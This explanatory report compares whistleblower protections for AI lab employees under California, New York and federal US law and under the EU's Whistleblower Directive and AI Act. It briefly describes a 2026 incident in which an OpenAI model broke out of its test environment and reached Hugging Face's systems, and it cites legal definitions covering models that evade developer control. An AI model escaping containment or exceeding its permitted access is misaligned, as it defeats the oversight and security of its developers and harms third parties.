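# Whistleblower protection laws for AI lab employees in the United States and the European Union

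## Why did ordinary whistleblower law leave AI lab employees exposed?

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work. Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which means punishing someone for a report through dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or similar means.

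Whistleblower laws matter at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because so few outsiders understand what happens there. Employees can detect risks far better than a regulator could, according to the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. But legislators wrote the existing statutes for industries whose dangers were familiar. Those statutes often protect only reports that somebody broke the law, so an employee who reports a danger that no law yet governs may have no protection.

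### How a whistleblower law works

Each of these laws defines who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what remedy they have if their employer retaliates. This four-part breakdown comes from *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization.

A report is a protected disclosure, one for which retaliation is illegal, only if it meets every condition on who makes it, what it contains and who receives it. An engineer who takes solid evidence of a crime to a newspaper has no claim under a statute that names only government agencies as recipients. A contractor who takes that evidence to the right agency also has no claim if the statute covers only employees. The usual standard is reasonable belief, which protects someone who had good grounds for a report even if it proves wrong.

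Remedies range from reinstatement and back pay to fines, but they do little for an employee who cannot prove why the employer acted. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) observes that almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Some statutes, including California's, therefore shift the burden of proof, so that once the employee has made an initial showing, the employer must prove a lawful reason for what it did.

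### The American patchwork

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has added protections one statute at a time, usually for one industry or one kind of wrongdoing. By 2012 the Congressional Research Service had counted at least 18 statutes with such provisions, on subjects as different as food safety and corporate finance (*Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*).

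The whistleblower laws most likely to apply to an AI company are financial. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies with AI products, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. The Dodd-Frank Act works in much the same way. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the example of a company that violates securities law when marketing its technology or courting investors. Neither statute would cover a researcher who thinks a model could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the company has also broken securities law.

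The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no law was broken. That test would suit this researcher, but the Act applies only to government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues note. It therefore doesn't protect an engineer who builds an AI model at a private lab, although it does protect a federal scientist who tests the same model.

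That leaves state law, above all California's, because so many of the companies are there. LawAI calls the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. The law is generous in several respects, and it applies in every industry. Employees may report to a government agency, including the police, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and they may testify before a public body. Under the wording in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that there was a violation, and the statute protects a report even if making it was part of the employee's job. It also bars employers from adopting or enforcing any rule that would prevent such a report.

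The report must, however, concern a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. California makes an exception for unsafe working conditions, which CSUSB, a California state university, lists in its notice to staff. That exception concerns the safety of employees, so it would cover a lab worker who reported dangerous wiring in the server room but not one who reported that the model running on those servers endangers the public.

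LawAI identifies two more weaknesses in Section 1102.5. It does not cover contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The state can also fine a company at most $10,000 for a violation, which is trivial for one with revenue in the hundreds of millions, but an employee who sues can also win damages and a court order.

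New York shows that a state can write the rule differently. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects an employee who, on reasonable belief, reports either a violation of law or a practice that creates "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. These have been separate grounds only since an amendment took effect in January 2022. Before then, courts routinely dismissed claims where the reported violation did not endanger public health, according to a 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. The legislature separated the grounds mainly to protect people who report tax evasion or sexual harassment, but the change also protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

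Section 740 also covers former employees and independent contractors. Unlike California's law, it requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem before going to a public body. Employees may skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, there is reason to expect that the employer would destroy evidence, or the supervisor already knows and will not act. An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and may ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay and benefits, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful or malicious conduct, punitive damages. It can also make the employee pay the employer's legal fees if the suit had no basis.

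Sources differ on how unusual New York is. Sayidali and colleagues treat it as the one exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations, while AIWI says "only a few states" have a danger standard. By either account, California did not have one in 2024.

### How the gap became visible

In May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Confidentiality terms are common in Silicon Valley, but it is unusual to enforce them by putting earned equity at risk. At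 a startup, that equity can be worth far more than the salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had resigned that April and refused to sign the exit papers. The equity at stake was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. OpenAI told Piper that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit papers had included a provision on canceling equity, said the company was changing it, and claimed not to have known about it. Documents leaked to Vox a few days later cast doubt on that claim, since Altman and other executives had reportedly signed papers containing such terms, as Gizmodo recounted. On May 23 the company apologized and released most former employees from the non-disparagement promise, except where both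 sides had made it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Press coverage brought about that retreat, and whistleblower law played little part in it. California's section 1102.5 might not have helped Kokotajlo anyway. In the New York Times report, he said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the "deployment safety board", which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review new models before release. He also said that some OpenAI employees believed the new version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft disputed this when the story appeared, saying that the tests had used no OpenAI model. Even if Kokotajlo was right, the companies had created the board themselves, so bypassing it would have broken a promise without obviously breaking a law. Kokotajlo also wanted to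 be free to speak in public, and neither section 1102.5 nor New York's section 740 lists the public or the press among its recipients.

Nondisclosure agreements made the gap in the statute worse. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, companies can use broad agreements to neutralize a whistleblower law unless the law makes those agreements unenforceable. Section 1102.5 limits what an employer may forbid, but only for reports of violations, so employees who wanted to warn about a lawful danger had no such protection from their contracts.

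On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, which Kokotajlo attributed to fear of retaliation. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

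The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to let employees discuss risks openly, with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets;
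- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last of these is the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first, and that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI replied that it already had channels for raising concerns, including an anonymous hotline. That answers part of the second request, but a company hotline doesn't help an employee whom the company then fires.

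### SB 1047 and the veto

The letter reached the California legislature within two weeks, when lawmakers were already considering SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the safety of very large AI models. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June 18 hearing, opened by quoting the letter's first paragraphs. At that stage, the bill's modest whistleblower clause protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was out of compliance with the bill, so it kept the old requirement of a violation.

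The clause had grown considerably by the time the bill passed at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of "covered models" and to their contractors and subcontractors. At first, covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The definition of "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisors who helped assess or manage the risk of critical harm.

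An employee could report that the developer had failed to meet the bill's safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially contributing to critical harm. The second ground applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", which closed the gap the letter had described, at least for the worst dangers. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. On both grounds, the employee needed reasonable cause to believe the information and had to report it to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Developers could not use employment terms to prevent such a report. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for an injunction, and the Attorney General could seek the Labor Code's existing civil penalty.

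The bill also required developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The standard for reporting there was lower, requiring only a good-faith belief that the company had broken any law, misled people about its safety protocol or failed to disclose known risks to employees. The person reporting would get monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors who weren't implicated would see the reports every quarter. However, the clause that banned retaliation mentioned only reports to the two state officials. Someone identified after using the internal channel would have had to rely largely on existing law for protection.

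The framework was a partial success for the signatories, and the National Law Review described it as a notable step towards addressing their concerns. It gave employees no right to go to the public, but the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could publish a redacted complaint when that served the public interest.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it operated in a high-risk setting. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before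 acting, but he wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis.

Newsom's veto message does not mention whistleblowers, so it gives no sign that the protections contributed to the veto or that he supported them. The whistleblower protections failed because they were part of a larger bill. Newsom's main objection applied less to them than to the rest of the bill, because an employee of a covered developer could report a critical risk from any AI model, including one below the size and cost thresholds. Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, a year later.

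### Two test cases

Two invented cases help to compare the laws. In both, a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco wants to warn someone who can act, but fears being fired for it. The cases don't specify the researcher's exact job or who receives the warning, because whether some laws apply depends on these details.

In Case A, the company has published a safety framework that promises certain tests before it releases a model, and the researcher learns that the company skipped one. In Case B, the company has run every test and broken neither the law nor its own rules, but the researcher believes with good reason that the next model is dangerous.

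The researcher in Case A had an uncertain claim under section 1102.5 as it stood in 2024. The framework was a voluntary promise, so a lawyer would have needed to connect the skipped test to a law, perhaps one against misleading customers or investors. New York's rule might not have helped, since a missing test does not by itself show a substantial and specific danger. SB 1047 would have removed the uncertainty by requiring developers to implement their safety protocols as written, which would have made the skipped test a violation.

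In Case B, by contrast, New York's rule fits well, provided that the danger is specific enough and the researcher first goes to a supervisor or has a reason not to. SB 1047 would also have covered the case if the feared harm was grave enough, but it was vetoed. San Francisco therefore remained under Section 1102.5, which did not protect the researcher.

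## What does US law protect now, and what would the federal bill add?

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. They depend on the rest of the law, which is mostly about transparency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

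Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

### Who may report what in California

These duties created new violations that employees could report. Section 1102.5 already protected any employee who reported a violation of law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for violations of its own provisions. A recruiter or an accountant at OpenAI may therefore report that the company ignored its framework or concealed an incident. LawAI points out that employees were never previously protected for correcting a company's public statements about its safety framework, although they can correct them only to the authorities.

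Only a covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. That is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

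- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety probably do. Critical safety incidents include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to a loss of property, so a security engineer might qualify. On a narrow reading, only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk would. A court may have to decide. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, but can do so by posting a general notice on the wall, which doesn't tell any particular person whether the law covers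 them.

A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services. An employee can report a violation of the law to that office under section 1102.5, but not a danger that doesn't break the law.

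Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The state must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). LawAI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore incorrect for the hotline. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

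Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. It works much like the one in SB 1047, with the same good-faith standard, monthly updates and quarterly reports to officers and directors. Unlike SB 1047's, the ban on retaliation covers reports to superiors, but it requires reasonable cause. LawAI notes that an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has used the channel properly, yet has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them. The law also does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out who made a report.

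### What a dismissed employee can win

An employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons independent of the report. While the case is pending, the employee can ask for a temporary injunction, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. The court may award legal fees to an employee who wins.

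Lawyers disagree about whether an employee who wins a case under SB 53 can receive damages. According to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, the law offers only injunctions and legal fees, whereas LawAI expects damages to be available too. The new sections don't mention damages, but they preserve all remedies under other state laws. Those include damages for a breach of section 1102.5, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to California employment law. Because section 1102.5 covers employees who report violations, the disagreement should matter mainly to those who report a lawful danger, whom only the new sections protect.

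A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its framework, failing to report an incident or making a false statement, but SB 53 left the penalty for retaliation at $10,000. Such a company could therefore be fined up to 100 times as much for skipping a promised test as for firing the employee who reported it.

### Why the law is so narrow

Legislators added some of the limits to answer the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly committee. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

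There was also a principled case for a narrow law. A working group that Newsom convened after the veto advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as a search engine. The committee argued that the three kinds of incident in SB 53 pass this test because each involves something that once took an expert. Limiting reporting to the staff responsible for critical safety incidents should also make reports better informed, because LawAI accepts that these staff are probably the best placed to judge the risks.

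These arguments justify the list of dangers better than they justify the other limits. Contractors often do the red-teaming that reveals a dangerous capability, so their expertise is a reason to include them. LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 victims unprecedented and contrasts it with New York's law, under which a danger to one person can be enough. The threshold also requires an employee to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition may exclude a model that would kill hundreds of people separately over several months. LawAI reads the definition as also excluding a cyberattack of any size that a human directs the model to carry out.

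SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who warns the public, even about an imminent danger. Reporting to the authorities does not guarantee a response either, since the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The Attorney General must produce annual summaries of covered employees' reports starting in January 2027, so there is no official count yet of how many people have used the law.

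### Which companies SB 53 reaches

In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. It had only public information, however, and SB 53 does not require companies to disclose how much computing power they use.

A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if the model is unreleased or still in training, so the true number of frontier developers may have been higher. Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also counts towards the threshold.

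At a frontier developer, SB 53's rules on reporting dangers that break no law apply to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model trained on broad data, regardless of the computing power used to train it. The duty to publish and follow a framework applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A covered employee could therefore report a catastrophic risk from a smaller model, but the company might not violate SB 53 by skipping a test it had promised to run on that model.

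The threshold may also miss a growing number of dangerous models. The Assembly committee noted that more efficient training may reduce the computing power needed to build one. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, has no computing threshold. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The sponsors argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging AI employees from taking concerns to the federal government (Sen. Coons's office, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

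The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in any role, and would cover almost any business that pays them for work. SB 53 does not mention former employees, so the federal bill would give a former employee in Kokotajlo's position a clearer right to speak to Congress, but not to the press.

These workers could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. They could also report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. In each case, they would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists. They could report to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a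 supervisor, or a colleague with authority to address the problem.

In 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this risk and warned the government. California's SB 53 would have protected that employee only if they had a role in managing such risks and foresaw more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill has neither requirement, and Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not read "substantial and specific" danger to mean a catastrophe.

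An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. The bill uses the complaint procedure and burden of proof from the statute that protects airline whistleblowers. As in California, the employee would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation.

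Employees could miss the deadline for the complaint they must file before suing. The airline statute allows only 90 days for it, and the bill sets no other deadline for that step. The bill's own time limits, which start at six years from the retaliation or three years from its discovery, apply only to the lawsuit.

Under the federal bill, an employee who won their case would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require an employee to go through arbitration, a private alternative to court, before seeking relief.

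### What critics would change

The most detailed critique comes from supporters of the bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employer could point to even a cosmetic response and argue that the employee had nothing to report. They also say that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The bill is somewhat less demanding, because a reasonable belief in both is enough. But the employee would still need grounds for two beliefs instead of one, and courts could take years to settle what counts as an appropriate response.

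Other objections to the bill concern people and reports that it leaves out. It covers only violations of federal law, so it would not protect someone who reported that a company had violated SB 53. It also leaves out researchers at independent evaluation organizations, who may see a lab's unreleased models without working for the lab. Employees on visas could still lose their right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs.

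The bill also does not protect public disclosure, which Gitau and colleagues would allow when other channels have failed or a serious danger is imminent. Its list of recipients omits outside evaluators, although contact with one, METR, figured in OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026, according to one of the three.

The compensation available under the bill may also be inadequate. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported data, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Gitau and colleagues think employees could probably recover vested equity under the bill, but courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity. The bill also imposes no fine for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue. They also propose a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report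 is retaliation, as California law already provides.

Whistleblowers can lose their cases because of how a law defines who is protected. Sarbanes-Oxley complaints also go through the Department of Labor, which dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, so those figures are a poor guide to an employee's chances today. But the independent evaluators whom S. 1792 omits could similarly lose their cases because they fall outside its definition.

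### Where the proposals stand

S. 1792 went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee on the day Grassley introduced it. It had gone no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in SA 6115, an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They say it adds contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. The amendment, SA 6115, competes with many others, including nearly ninety with numbers just below it that the Congressional Record (2026) lists for June 24. The Senate ordered these amendments "to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call them up later. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described the protections as proposals. The defense bill usually becomes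 law in the second half of December, so the amendment's outcome may be clear by the end of 2026.

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a much broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026), which includes a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

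Of these proposals, the Great American AI Act most clearly threatens SB 53. S. 1792 has no clause that overrides state law, and SA 6115 probably has none either, since its protections are nearly identical. The House draft, by contrast, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode SB 53's transparency rules, employees could no longer report violations of them, even if California's ban on retaliation survived. Employees would then depend on whatever federal duties replaced those rules.

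### The two cases under both laws

In Case A, the company skipped a test that its framework promised. If the company is a large frontier developer and the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, skipping the test now violates SB 53. Researchers in any job may report the violation to any government agency or to a superior, and can rely on section 1102.5 if the company retaliates. A frontier developer with less revenue has no duty to follow a framework, but it might still break the law by publicly claiming to have run the test. At a company below the computing threshold, the researcher's legal position is as uncertain as it was in 2024.

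S. 1792 would add little in Case A because the company broke a California rule. To be protected by the bill, the researcher would need good reason to think that the company had also violated a federal law, perhaps by misleading investors, or that skipping the test meant neglecting a specific danger.

In Case B, where the company has broken no rule but its next model seems dangerous, protection depends much more on the researcher's job. At a frontier developer, someone who tests whether models could help make biological weapons is almost certainly a covered employee and may take evidence of such a risk to the Attorney General. A colleague who works on making training faster may have no protection for reporting the same evidence. SB 53 would not protect either of them for warning that a model's bad medical advice will kill patients one at a time, because those deaths would not come from a single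 incident of a kind the law lists.

Under S. 1792, either researcher could give either warning at an AI company of any size, and could take it directly to Congress. The company would probably argue that it responded appropriately because it ran every test. Since the company followed all its own rules, the researcher would have to show good reason to believe that those rules were not enough.

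## What has EU law protected since August 2026?

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The protection comes from *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, public health and data protection. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*).

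Before August 2026, the Directive covered a report about AI only if it also concerned a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive already protected people who reported breaches of it. That argument now matters mainly to people who suffered retaliation for reports made before August 2026.

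### What the Directive guarantees

The Directive covers people who learned of a breach through work. They include employees, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, self-employed people, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. California's laws leave out contractors. The Directive also covers former employees and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Its ban on retaliation extends to people who help with a report, and to the whistleblower's colleagues or relatives who could face retaliation at work.

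The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. The definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording, attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that are "very likely to occur". An employee therefore does not have to wait until the company has released a model unlawfully before reporting.

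Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, and each member state must designate authorities to receive external reports. Employees can report to an authority without telling the company first. The company or authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, although an authority may take six in justified cases. People who report to an EU body instead of a national authority get the same protection.

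Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the Directive also protects some people who go public. They qualify if they have already reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within the time limit. A report to the company alone is not enough, although Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AIWI) suggest otherwise in their guide. Employees may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

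An employee who sues has to prove only that they made a report and then suffered some harm, such as dismissal, a bad reference or blacklisting. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had justified grounds. In California and under the federal bill, the employee must first show that the report contributed to the employer's decision. The Directive also requires full compensation, though national law determines the details.

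No contract, including an arbitration agreement, can waive these rights. A non-disparagement agreement like OpenAI's could therefore not stop someone from making a report that the Directive protects. An employee may disclose trade secrets if they reasonably believe this is necessary to reveal a breach. They could still face prosecution for a separate crime, such as hacking, committed to obtain the information.

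### When a danger becomes a breach

The Directive's main limit is that it protects reports of breaches but not reports of dangers that break no law. It has no equivalent of the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" test. How much this matters depends on which dangers the AI Act already requires companies to address.

The most relevant duty requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including risks from a model's development and use, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. Providers must also run state-of-the-art evaluations, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A systemic risk arises from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale. It includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. Unlike SB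 53's definition of catastrophic risk, this definition doesn't require a minimum number of victims or a single incident.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the EU threshold is under review.

Article 55 makes many dangers reportable. If a company knows that its model could help someone make a biological weapon and has neither studied nor reduced that risk, it is probably in breach. If the company has done both, a breach is harder to judge, because Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

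The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, leaves much of that judgment to the company. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the Code, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must justify those criteria, include a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

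An employee who only disagrees with where the company set its limit for acceptable risk may therefore struggle to identify a breach. Evidence that the company overlooked a risk, used outdated tests or left out the safety margin would make a stronger case. The employee does not have to be right about the law, because reasonable grounds are enough.

The Act's coverage of unreleased models is less certain. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the EU market. But if a company is about to release a model without the required safeguards, an employee can report that as a likely breach.

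If the company plans to use the model only internally, Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect a report. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) suggests that it would. It explains that a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. This rule has an exception for purely internal uses, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission's view does not bind the courts, and a lab that uses a model only in its California offices could argue that the model has not reached the EU market.

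### What the Code asks of companies

The Code addresses retaliation only weakly. Signatories commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture", and the Code lists examples of possible signs of one. These include informing workers of the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person reasonably believes the information is true.

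That example is broader than the Directive in one respect, because it covers risks even where there is no breach. But signing the Code does not commit a company to every example, and the Code gives a fired employee no remedy. Signatories make a firmer promise to independent evaluators of their released models, which is that they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' tests or published findings if the evaluators follow certain rules.

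When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of this chapter named whistleblower protection as a remaining legal gap. They recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office launched a whistleblower channel on November 24, 2025. It is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of certain AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, and the office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox.

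According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and tells the whistleblower within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case. It should give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, adds that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. AIWI also notes that outsiders cannot verify these safeguards.

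The tool accepts some reports that the Directive doesn't protect. When it launched, the Commission also invited reports of activities "that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", without requiring a breach. An employee could therefore use the tool to report a dangerous but lawful activity and have no claim under the Directive if the company identified and fired them.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to act on what it learns. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In serious cases, it can have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

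The office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", so a report may lead to talks with the company well before any penalty. Providers of models that went on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

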